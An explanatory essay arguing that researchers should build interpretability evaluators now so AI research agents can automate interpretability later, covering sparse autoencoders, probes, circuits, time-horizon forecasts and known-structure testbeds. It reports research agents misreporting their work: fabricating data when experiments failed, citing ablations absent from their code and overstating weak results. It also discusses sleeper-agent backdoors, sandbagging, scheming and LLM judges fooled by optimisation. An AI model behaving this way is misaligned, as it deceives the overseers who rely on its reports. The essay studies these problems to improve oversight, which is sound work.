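# Building interpretability evaluators now so that AI agents can do the research later

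## Interpretability, research agents and evaluators

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. A network such as the language model behind a chatbot learns its abilities from data, so its developers do not choose the procedures it ends up using and mostly do not know them. Interpretability researchers try to work out these procedures from the network's internal numbers, which they can read and change. For most of the field's history, people did this by hand. AI agents can now do parts of the work, and some researchers want the field to respond by building evaluators, which are tests that score interpretability work automatically. Agents could later use them to try many improvements without an expert reading each one.

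### What researchers look at inside a network

A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. A language model given the text "the capital of France is" and then "the capital of Italy is" uses the same weights both times, but its activations differ, and so does the next word. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) uses this pair of prompts to explain patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run into the other. If copying one component's activation from the Italian run into the French one moves the answer from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component matters to the difference between the two answers. Patching cannot locate whatever both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Methods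 that use a model's internals, as patching does, are called white-box, while black-box methods use only inputs and outputs.

A single neuron, one number among the activations, often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. The simplest such structure is a direction, a fixed pattern across the activations that can be present more or less strongly. Researchers have found a direction associated with refusing a request. Adding it to the activations while the model runs makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. This technique is called steering. Successful steering does not show that the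 direction alone controls refusal, because undiscovered structures may also contribute.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds many features at once, without anyone naming them beforehand. It is a small network trained to approximate a list of activations, h, as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. This is written h ≈ Dz, where D holds the dictionary's directions and z records how strongly each one is present, with nearly all of z equal to zero. The standard training objective is to minimise the average of ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. With typical settings, a list of 1,000 activations might get a dictionary of 8,000 directions, of which a few dozen are active on any one word. Training doesn't label the features, so a person or a language model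 has to read the texts that activate feature 4,117 most strongly and guess that it stands for, say, legal Latin.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a particular computation. For example, a language model given the string A B C A B will tend to predict C. In a small two-layer model, this prediction comes from two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. One head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". The other head, operating at the second B, uses that information to attend to C and raises the probability of predicting it.

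A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to see whether the activations contain a piece of information. Barez and colleagues describe one used on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when the input gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. The probe was just the difference between the model's average activations when it answers yes to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous and its average activations when it answers no. It distinguished triggering inputs from harmless ones with an AUROC above 99%, where AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. That is accurate enough for an alarm, but it does not establish that the model uses the information, since a probe can succeed by detecting something merely correlated with its target.

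### Research agents and the "dream problem"

A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results over many steps with little human input. Suppose its task is to find the circuit by which a model completes "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna", a behaviour called indirect object identification. The agent writes a plan and then code that ablates attention heads (deletes their contribution) one at a time. It runs the code, sees which deletions hurt the model's answer, forms a hypothesis about what those heads do, and designs the next experiment to test it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies an agent that designs its own experiments like this and refines its analysis as results come in. Human researchers work in much the same way. Sharkey and colleagues describe the process as decomposing a network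 into parts, describing what each part does and validating the description, returning to an earlier step whenever validation fails.

In the conference talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the computer scientist Chenhao Tan (2025) called the field a "dream problem" for AI research agents. The experiments need only a model and some computing power, so an agent doesn't have to wait for a laboratory. Many of the claims are causal, and an agent can test them by intervening on the model, for instance by ablation. Toolkits for the common experiments already exist. According to Tan, a general coding agent such as Claude Code will look for a circuit if someone simply tells it to. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), including Tan, add in *The Story is Not the Science* that the field's methods follow fairly standard patterns, which makes it easier to isolate what went wrong when a study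 fails.

The point about causal testing is the strongest part of this case, but the results of an intervention can be misread. Deleting a component may leave behaviour unchanged because another component does the same job, and overwriting activations can put a network into states it never enters in normal use. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, so even a good circuit leaves some of the variance unexplained. An agent may also not run the test at all. Tan showed one agent whose "validation" of a circuit only checked whether a component appeared on a list of source components, and described others whose reports mentioned ablation studies that were nowhere in the code. In Tan's view, the bottleneck had moved by 2025 from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produced.

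### What an evaluator is, and what it scores

An evaluator is a procedure that scores a method, an explanation or an agent's finding without fresh expert judgement each time. Experts may do a lot of work beforehand to choose the cases, write the correct answers and set the scoring rule, but scoring a new candidate then requires only computation. Peer review is therefore not an evaluator, and neither is a study that recruits new human judges for every explanation. Automated checks can be much faster than expert ones. When Bai and colleagues asked human experts to check interpretability research against a fixed checklist and rerun the experiments, each check took 2.2 hours on average. Their automated checker, MechEvalAgent, usually took under half an hour on work that agents had produced.

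It matters whether a score belongs to a method or an explanation. A method is a procedure for producing explanations, such as a recipe for training SAEs, and its score is normally an average over many features, behaviours or models. An explanation is a claim about one network, for instance that two particular heads produce the prediction after the sequence A B C A B.

Barez and colleagues give formulas for scoring a claim of this sort. Write M for the model's performance on the behaviour in question. Then

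- necessity = 1 − M(circuit ablated) / M(whole model)
- sufficiency = M(circuit alone) / M(whole model)

where "alone" means that reference values replace the activations of everything outside the circuit. If a model is right 90% of the time, falls to 18% without the circuit and manages 63% with nothing else, the circuit scores 0.8 for necessity and 0.7 for sufficiency.

An agent is the system that does the research, and its score should indicate how well it will do on the next problem. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), an evaluator for agents, had ten of them search for SAE features and compared their selections with reference features from experts.

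*Can we safely automate alignment research* draws a related distinction between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it, such as an AI, and notes that most real evaluation mixes the two. A case from Bai and colleagues shows how this mixing can mislead. An agent was asked to replicate published work on indirect object identification, and its report concluded that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. In the agent's own experiment, however, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, when a faithful circuit should retain most of it. An evaluator that only compared the conclusion with the literature would have passed the report. The published explanation may well be right, since it rests on other people's experiments, but the agent still did bad research because its own experiment didn't support its conclusion. Bai and colleagues suspect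 that the agent was repeating something memorised from its training data, which it couldn't do for a network that nobody has studied.

Scores for methods similarly fail to transfer. An SAE recipe can do well on average but produce no useful feature for the concept somebody needs. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on a model's general pretraining text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one.

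As for where the score comes from, there are four main options:

- Researchers can plant the structure in advance, for example by compiling a short program into a network's weights, and check whether a method recovers it.
- They can compare a finding with what human experts have concluded about the same network.
- They can measure usefulness on a practical task, as *Prospects for alignment automation* proposes, by asking how much a white-box method improves on black-box ones.
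- They can look for a general measure of explanatory quality, such as how short a description of the network's behaviour an explanation makes possible.

### Why a bad explanation can survive

Research on making models more capable usually has a score from the start. Image classifiers, for example, can be scored by their accuracy on a test set. In *karpathy/autoresearch*, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent uses a score to improve the code that trains a small language model. It changes something such as the architecture or the batch size, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures how many bits the model needs per byte of validation text, where fewer is better. If the number falls, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it reverts it and tries something else. This process, called hill-climbing, gets through about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.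 A bad idea takes up only five minutes, and nobody has to judge whether the reasoning behind it made sense. If an agent produced 100 interpretability findings overnight, the experts in Bai and colleagues' study would need about 220 hours to check them.

Some safety research has this advantage too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour. This was possible because public benchmarks already measured failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

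An explanation of a network has no such test by default. The network produces the same outputs whatever anyone writes about it, so a false explanation breaks nothing. There is also no correct explanation to check against, because training built the mechanism and nobody wrote it down. A reader can judge straight away whether an explanation sounds plausible, but plausible explanations are easy to produce. A common way to explain a direction in activation space is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for a theme. Sharkey and colleagues point to work in which this method yielded plausible themes for directions that researchers had picked arbitrarily. In another study, on the language model BERT, people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from. Nothing in the procedure would have raised an error in either case. Barez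 and colleagues complain that researchers tend to show how understandable their explanations are and focus less on whether they are faithful, meaning true to the computation that the network performs.

An SAE's training objective measures only reconstruction and sparsity. Sharkey and colleagues note that making the dictionary ever larger and sparser would, in the limit, assign one entry to each data point, which would reconstruct everything but be harder to interpret. An agent told to minimise the objective would have no reason to stop before that point. Interventions can provide a better check if someone has first decided which intervention to run, what baseline to compare it with and what result would count against the explanation.

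## The argument for building evaluators first

The argument for putting human effort into evaluators now, and leaving much of the interpretability research itself to agents, has five premises:

1. Agents make the most reliable progress on work that a program can score.
2. Interpretability lacks scores that agents could safely pursue.
3. People can specify good scores before interpretability itself advances.
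4. Methods that reach high scores will help with safety.
5. Evaluators take long enough to build that people must start before the agents are ready.

If all of these hold, a month a researcher spends finding one more circuit today is worth less than it looks, because an agent with a good score to optimize will soon find circuits much faster. Work on developing that score stays valuable for as long as agents can use the score.

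Most of the argument comes from *Prospects for alignment automation*, which Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute posted in March 2025. Pfau expects agents to automate interpretability by improving methods against tasks that a good method should help with, so people would mainly need to supply the tasks. The post includes a forecast of when agents will be capable enough, but it doesn't include an estimate of how long the evaluators would take to build, which is also needed to conclude that the work should start now.

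### Progress with and without a score

Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This requires a score that is accurate and easy to compute, which coding and mathematics provide. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly about programming and mathematics, and warns that harder-to-verify work may not have seen the same speedup. AI companies have also deliberately targeted those two areas, so automatic scoring can't explain all of the speedup, though it is one reason the areas make good targets.

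METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested models on some tasks without such a score and published the results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of them good enough (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did (also covered in Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). There were only a few tasks like this, so the results show a gap but are weak evidence of its size.

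The interpretability company Goodfire found the same gap with its own agents. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* points out that an agent adding a feature to a program can keep working until the test suite passes, while an agent running an experiment has no such signal for when to give up and accept a null result. The agents erred towards optimism. Some made up data when a bug or a failed download blocked the real experiment. Some described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal" (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's alarms that are right with the share of true cases it catches). Others accepted "miraculous" results of 100% accuracy caused by their own errors.

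Interpretability already has some scores. *SAEScientist-Bench* grades agents against features that experts chose. MechEvalAgent, an automated checker built by Bai and colleagues, agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that the human reviewers had missed. It is useful for reviewing research, but having agents optimize for its score is risky. Suppose an agent produces 100 explanations, of which 10 are correct, and a checker correctly classifies 80% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The checker will pass 8 correct explanations and 18 wrong ones, so more than two-thirds of what passes is wrong. That share may be even higher if the agent can see its score and revise its work, because it can learn which errors the checker misses.

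For this reason Pfau rules out LLM judges as targets for optimisation. An agent would learn the judge's biases instead of the network's structure. Comparing findings with known answers is safer, but there are none for ordinary networks. Agents' findings are also open-ended and can vary a lot between runs, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. So the premise that interpretability lacks safe scores seems right, if a "safe" score is one that stays accurate while an agent tries to raise it.

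### Why interpretability might allow automatic verification

Pfau's solution starts by defining interpretability unusually broadly, as any white-box method that improves on black-box ones. Researchers can therefore test a method on questions about a model's behaviour, which they can often answer without understanding the model.

One of Pfau's examples is predicting which of N possible training examples would improve a model most. If there are 100, researchers can train 100 copies of the model, each on a different example, and see which copy improves most. This is slow, but it requires no theory of what happens inside the network, and it only has to be done once. Researchers can then use the result to score any number of interpretability methods. A method does well if it uses the model's internals to predict the best example with much less computation than the brute-force search.

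The tasks don't have to concern safety. Pfau asks for behaviours that are hard to predict from outside, easy to check, and in principle easier to predict with knowledge of the internals. A few bad choices would do limited harm, because a task where knowing the internals doesn't help gives no useful signal and slows the search down, but doesn't reward a false explanation.

Pfau thinks work on corrigibility and power-seeking is different. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down, and power-seeking is the pursuit of more resources or influence than a task calls for. Much of this research tries to make a loose concept precise. Someone who could write a program to score proposed definitions of corrigibility would already know the right definition, or at least a good deal about it. A brute-force search could not supply the answer, however much computing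 power was available.

This contrast seems to be more between kinds of question than between fields. Researchers can count how often a model resists shutdown in 200 test scenarios, and an agent could try to lower the number. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents did something similar with benchmarks for other kinds of misbehaviour. Interpretability also has conceptual questions that nobody can settle by brute force, such as what makes one explanation simpler than another. It looks easier to verify in Pfau's post partly because the post focuses on the part about predicting behaviour.

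### Whether finding the measure is the unsolved problem

One objection is that if people knew how to score interpretability, they would already have solved most of it. Pfau partly agrees, acknowledging that progress in the field depends heavily on how researchers define simplicity. One response is to look for a single general measure of how good an explanation is, which is the aim of a theoretical programme at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Pfau is more optimistic about using many different tasks and testing methods on tasks the agent hasn't seen. This approach doesn't require a theoretical breakthrough, only that useful methods score higher than useless ones.

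Even so, it doesn't avoid theory entirely, because a score of this kind has to combine accuracy with the amount of computation used. Suppose one method predicts behaviour correctly 80% of the time, and another manages 85% with ten times as much computation. Which is better depends on how much extra computation a gain in accuracy is worth, and the tasks don't determine that. Pfau concedes that the scheme might work only if this trade-off is tuned precisely, and that finding the right setting by trial and error might take too many resources.

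A commenter on *Prospects for alignment automation* was willing to believe that the process would automate some kind of research, but doubted that it would be interpretability research, since the method's account of the network need not make sense to a person. Pfau agreed that the output might not be an interpretability method in the current sense, but kept the word because the method would work by reading the network's weights and a second model could use the results without special training. Another commenter suggested that agents might be able to automate faithfulness, but that someone would still have to make sure that higher scores went with better human comprehension.

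Researchers who are building these systems have a similar disagreement. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, an agenda from the University of Oxford, Barez asks what the ground truth for interpretability is and gives a different answer from Pfau's. Barez contrasts the agenda with Predictive Concept Decoders, which other researchers trained on about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text to predict a model's behaviour from 16 active concepts. Barez warns that such a system can keep getting better at prediction while its explanations sound right but don't help an expert catch an error. In the Oxford agenda, an explanation is good if experts can use it to spot the model's mistakes and fix them by changing the part of the network it points to. This disagreement about ground truth, which more engineering won't resolve, would lead Barez and Pfau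 to build different evaluators, and a method could do well on one and badly on the other.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, makes the sceptic's point about alignment research as a whole. Africa thinks AI is rapidly taking over technical execution, and that the bottleneck is now turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. AI systems can suggest ways to formalise a concern, but they can't replace human judgement about whether a formalisation captures it. In March 2026, Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

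If Africa is right, writing an evaluator is probably harder than Pfau suggests, because it means formalising what researchers want from an explanation. That weakens the argument for evaluators, but agents can't yet do this kind of work for themselves, which is a reason for people to do it. The premise that good scores can come before better interpretability looks plausible if the goal is to predict a model's behaviour from its internals. It is unproven if the goal is for people to understand the model, and Pfau's definition doesn't address this.

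### What successful automation would produce

Suppose that the scheme works, and agents find methods that score far higher than anything people have designed. Pfau gives five possibilities for what those methods would look like, with a credence (a subjective probability) for each:

- **Full decompilation (5%).** The method translates the network into something like a readable program, whose concepts correspond to human ones.
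- **Better features and circuits (35%).** The method finds structures that generalise today's features and circuits and account for much of the network's performance. Pfau gives the example of leaving one order of magnitude of computing power unexplained. Roughly, the explained part would perform as well as a network trained with a tenth of the computation.
- **A bag of tools (25%).** The method is a collection of devices for particular tasks, such as small networks that each read off one kind of answer. They work, but they give researchers no systematic insight.
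- **No use for the internals (15%).** Methods that treat the model purely as a function from inputs to outputs win on every score.
- **Something else (20%).**

The credences are about where progress would settle for a year after the first successes. Pfau gives a combined 40% to full decompilation and better features and circuits, and another 40% to methods that ignore the internals and a bag of tools. So even if agents raise the scores, Pfau thinks researchers are as likely to get no systematic account of the network as to get one. Pfau suspects that methods ignoring the internals would come first. Rewarding short descriptions of the network might prevent both of the outcomes without insight, so a lot depends on how people design the score.

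Pfau thinks full decompilation would come close to solving alignment. The other outcomes would be useful mainly for control, meaning methods that limit the harm an untrusted model can do. Pfau gives two examples, assuming that the agents have found better features and circuits. In the first, researchers want to know whether a model is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) or just failing. The agents would have developed their method partly on tasks about how much a model's performance improves with better prompts. The structures that matter for those tasks overlap with those that matter for sandbagging, so there is a good chance the method will work for sandbagging too.

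The second example is a model that is scheming towards a long-term goal. If the goal plays out over ten times more text than any input in the tasks that shaped the method, we have no particular reason to expect the method to have picked out the structures that represent the goal. Scoring the method directly on a search for inputs that make a model misbehave has a different problem, because something has to recognise the misbehaviour. If an LLM judge does this, enough optimisation will find inputs that fool it.

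This weakens the premise about safety. High scores would probably help researchers learn what a model can do, but Pfau's own example suggests that they might not help much with long-term deception, which is one of the main reasons for wanting to look inside a model. The broader worry that scores draw researchers towards whatever is easy to measure is a separate objection.

### When agents will be able to do the research

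Pfau's forecast uses time horizons, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Pfau guesses that open-ended interpretability research, including inventing new approaches, needs a horizon of between 40 and 1,000 hours, and assumes that horizons double every 100 to 250 days. Using probability distributions over both numbers, Pfau predicts with 66% confidence that this research will be automated between 2027 and 2030.

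A rough version of the sum is easy to do by hand. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of a little under an hour, so take one hour as the starting point. Successive doublings give 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, which means that 40 hours comes between the fifth and sixth doubling. Four more give 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 hours, so 1,000 hours takes almost exactly ten. In general

number of doublings = log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

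and multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait. The table includes 200 hours because it is halfway between 40 and 1,000 in doublings.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 1 hour | Date if each takes 100 days | Date if each takes 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 5.3 | September 2026 | November 2028 |
| 200 hours | 7.6 | April 2027 | June 2030 |
| 1,000 hours | 10.0 | December 2027 | January 2032 |

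The extreme dates are further apart than Pfau's because each combines two extreme assumptions, and both are less likely to hold than either alone. A 66% interval excludes many of those combinations.

Progress since then has been near the fast end. In January, Cotra (2026) predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Kinniment and colleagues' November update puts recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal. Going from one hour to 40 in the 20 months between the two dates means doubling about every 114 days.

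With 40 hours as the new starting point, the bottom of Pfau's range has already been reached. The 200-hour midpoint is 2.3 doublings away, and the 1,000-hour top is 4.6 doublings away. If each doubling continues to take 3.6 months, the midpoint would arrive around August 2027 and the top in April 2028, 17 months from now. If progress slowed to Pfau's most pessimistic rate of 250 days per doubling, the top would arrive in January 2030.

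The starting point is uncertain, but this has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. In the task suite behind METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer had measured human times, and in the newest suite the human times are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by a little over four months. The number of hours a piece of research takes is a bigger uncertainty. Pfau points out that if parts of the research can run in parallel, perhaps only the longest unbroken part should count, which would bring the date forward.

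More importantly, METR's horizons come mostly from tasks with checkable answers. Faisal describes an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam of internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon on real workplace tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 to 41 times longer. That is a little over five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, every date in the updated forecast would be 18 or 19 months later, and the 1,000-hour horizon would arrive in late 2029.

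Which forecast applies to interpretability may depend on whether good evaluators exist. A reliable score would make interpretability research look more like METR's original tasks, where the earlier dates are more relevant, than like ordinary workplace tasks, where the later dates are. Very roughly, evaluators could bring automated interpretability forward by a year and a half. This figure gives only a sense of the size of the effect, because it applies Naam's ratio to a kind of work that Naam didn't study.

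### Whether agents could build the evaluators later

If agents can do month-long research projects in the second half of 2027, they might also be able to write their own evaluators. According to Faisal, METR rated every model's attempts at its evaluation-design task "clearly below the bar" a year before the latest round. In the latest round, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", although METR still didn't find any of the results good enough to use. With another year of similar progress, agents would become competent at designing evaluations at about the same time as they became competent at long research projects. People who had spent that year building evaluators by hand would have saved very little time.

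Evaluators may also not take long to build. Pfau thinks about 25 tasks would be enough to divide between developing methods and testing them. A small team could plausibly write that many in a few months, which is less than the time left before the 200-hour midpoint.

METR's experience suggests more caution. *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded METR's suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and performed so close to the suite's ceiling that, as Cotra notes, its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the upper limit was 5.5 times the central estimate. One new model had undone the improvement, even though METR had one of the best sets of hard tasks in the world. Pfau's tasks should be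 easier to extend, because their answers are computed and nobody has to pay experts to spend days on each task. Still, anyone who waits until the agents arrive to start building evaluators is likely to fall behind them.

The better reason to start early is that somebody has to check the evaluators. An evaluator that an agent writes will produce numbers whether or not they mean anything. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a later paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Pfau, warns that agents could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if they aren't scheming to sabotage the work. One reason is that alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. Deciding whether a test measures the right thing seems to be a clear example, and METR used its own staff to judge the evaluations that models designed. If the same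 agent writes both the test and the method, it may also make the same mistake in both. For example, it might assume that a component doesn't matter if deleting it has no effect, and then write a test that never includes a backup component.

People can break this circle with a few evaluators that don't depend on an agent's judgement. If researchers have planted a mechanism in a network, or found the answer to a question by brute force, they can check whether an agent's new evaluator ranks a correct explanation above one they know is wrong. Building these few evaluators is a much smaller job than building every evaluator agents will ever use. Starting early helps, because researchers need these reference cases before they have agent-written evaluators to check, and they need to keep some of the cases hidden from the agents.

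*Can we safely automate alignment research* offers a reason to worry less. Difficulty evaluating research also slows the automation of AI capabilities research and other valuable work, so companies will work hard to solve it. Some of the results should carry over, such as tools that catch invented data or experiments that an agent never ran. But a company that wants a better coding model can usually tell whether it has one without explaining how the model works, so commercial research is less likely to supply networks with known internal structure.

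So a weaker claim is more convincing, which is that people should start now on a small set of evaluators they can trust independently of agents, and let agents build most of the rest. It doesn't seem true that people must build every evaluator before the agents are ready.

### Other uses of the same researchers

The people who would build evaluators could instead keep developing interpretability methods by hand. This option looks worse as research ideas become easier to carry out, a change that Africa expects will make senior researchers with good judgement more valuable. But some research by hand also helps people build evaluators. For instance, researchers found that arbitrary directions in a network can yield plausible themes, so a test can now include such directions to see whether they fool a method. Without such work, it would be hard to know which mistakes an evaluator should catch.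 Research by hand that looks for ways explanations fail therefore seems to have more lasting value than using a familiar method to find another circuit.

They could also build tools for agents. Goodfire says its biggest lesson was to give agents a live notebook, where code runs in small pieces and a large model stays loaded between them. After a trivial error, the agent can rerun one short piece, when it might otherwise have to restart a long script. Goodfire gave its agent, Scribe, a genomics model, an SAE and the *E. coli* genome, and asked it to find interesting features. Scribe found one that responds to ribosomal RNA, which researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported.

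Tools like this are useful immediately, while evaluators may not be. But the tools could also lose their value sooner. Goodfire expects many of its agents' bad habits to disappear as the underlying models improve, and thinks that agents will increasingly need only the well-documented software that human teams should have anyway. Better tools also don't check the agents' results, and faster agents add to the backlog of results awaiting human review. Goodfire argues that this backlog is fairly harmless because an unread experiment doesn't stop anyone from working on a related question, whereas a large program that nobody understands can. That is true of exploratory research, but someone has to check a result before a developer uses it to decide whether a model is safe to release.

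A third option is to wait for agents that can design both the methods and the evaluators. Progress on METR's evaluation-design task makes this more attractive than it was a year ago. But Pfau argues that automated interpretability matters most if it arrives while behavioural methods are still enough to keep AI systems under control, because people could then use the results to develop stronger methods. If it arrives later, people may have to rely on research by agents they can no longer control. An 18-month delay could therefore do more harm than the loss of 18 months of interpretability research.

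In the Oxford agenda, Barez instead proposes working on the agent, its tools, the explanations and the ways of testing them at the same time, and sets out eight research questions that form a pipeline. In the main example, a family doctor uses an AI system for diagnosis. The system explains that it linked a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common in that age group. The doctor knows that this assumption doesn't hold for a group the patient belongs to, and tells the system. An agent then finds which internal components carry the assumption, compares several ways of editing them, makes a permanent change and checks for side effects, such as the system no longer considering iron deficiency in other patients.

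Barez wants to scale this up by collecting corrections from experts, and to measure success by how many of the model's errors the experts catch and how efficiently they make decisions. Unlike Pfau's score, this tests human understanding directly, but it is much slower. An agent can't try 100 changes overnight if each one needs a doctor's opinion, so an expert's correction only counts as an evaluator once somebody has turned it into a case that a program can score.

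Experts can also be wrong. In another of the agenda's examples, a patient has a cough and is short of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. Barez treats this as a mistake, arguing that the model overlooked the flight and that jet lag is the more reasonable diagnosis. But breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lungs, and jet lag doesn't explain it. A permanent edit in favour of jet lag would make the model more dangerous. The expert would approve of the edit and the model's explanation might be faithful, so checking for approval and faithfulness wouldn't reveal the problem. Catching it would require a set of cases with confirmed diagnoses, collected independently of the experts who make the corrections.

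## Testbeds whose inner structure is known in advance

Testbeds are the evaluators that depend least on anyone's judgement. They are models or datasets that researchers build with a known right answer, called the ground truth. Researchers who compile a program into a network's weights, for instance, know exactly how the network works. If they instead plant a bad behaviour in a language model, they know what the model does but not which mechanism inside it is responsible.

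### Functions with a known description

The testbeds least like a language model are mostly plain functions, with no network to look inside. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 of them. One returns the capital of any country, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. An agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs and describes the function in words or code. A program can score code by running it. For functions on numbers, the agent's code passes if its mean squared error over inputs from −128 to 128 is less than a tenth of the function's mean square. To score a description in words, a language model picks which of three input-output pairs fits it.

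The best agent in 2023 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Descriptions tended to capture the general rule and miss local exceptions like the South American one. Agents have improved so much since then that the figure is mainly of historical interest. The more lasting limitation is that FIND is a black-box test, so an agent can do well on it by running good experiments without being able to make sense of a network's weights.

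### Networks that run a known program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs into transformers, the type of network behind language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One example computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program first marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr turns the marking step into a feed-forward layer and the averaging step into an attention head. If an interpretability method identifies the attention head as the part that recognises "x", evaluators can mark it wrong without consulting an expert.

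Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy, with most weights and activations at zero and each program variable in its own dimensions. A method could recover much of the program just by watching which numbers change, but it would fail on a network that had learned the same task from data. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), whose *TracrBench* is a set of 121 compiled programs, therefore recommend using compiled networks to test methods but not to develop them, which makes these networks a poor target for an agent to optimize against.

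Compiled networks are easy to make in large numbers. GPT-4 wrote 49 of the 121 programs correctly and people had to write the rest, but current models would presumably do much better. A pipeline compares each compiled network with an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, which catches most mistakes without anyone having to trust the model that wrote the program. This makes the work safer to hand over to agents than building most other evaluators.

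Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made the networks more realistic by training them. During training, they swap some of the network's activations between inputs (known as patching), make the same swap in the corresponding part of the known program, and penalise the network if the two outputs differ.

A network could give the right outputs and respond correctly to every swap while components that are supposed to do nothing contribute part of the answer. So Gupta and colleagues also swap activations in those components and penalise any change in the output. They trained 86 small networks, most of them in one to eight hours on a single GPU. The weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network, and a standard circuit-finding tool behaves more similarly on these networks and ordinarily trained ones.

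ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see whether they matter, had performed about as well as subnetwork probing on circuits that people had found by hand, but it was clearly better on 16 InterpBench networks (p ≈ 0.0004). Subnetwork probing may have done worse partly because of how the networks were made. It relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues noticed that the networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because they had been trained to 100% accuracy. Small gradients don't rule out good performance, though, since edge attribution patching with integrated gradients also uses them and was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

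Training also makes the ground truth less certain. A compiler writes the weights directly, but researchers have to test whether a trained network has the intended circuit. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only the components in the circuit affected the output, but when they set activations to zero, other components did too. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not be an entirely accurate ground truth, although many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test.

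Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of these circuits to score agents. An agent receives the circuit and must explain what each component does. Unlike indirect object identification, these circuits have no well-known published explanation that the agent could remember. The best agent chose the right role out of five for 79% of the 163 components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role.

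Agents also had to describe each component in words, and two LLM judges scored the descriptions. The best average was only 0.59 out of 1. Planting the answer means the correct answer is known, but something still has to decide whether a written description matches it. The choice of role would be a safer optimisation target than these judged scores, and so would code that a program can run.

### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

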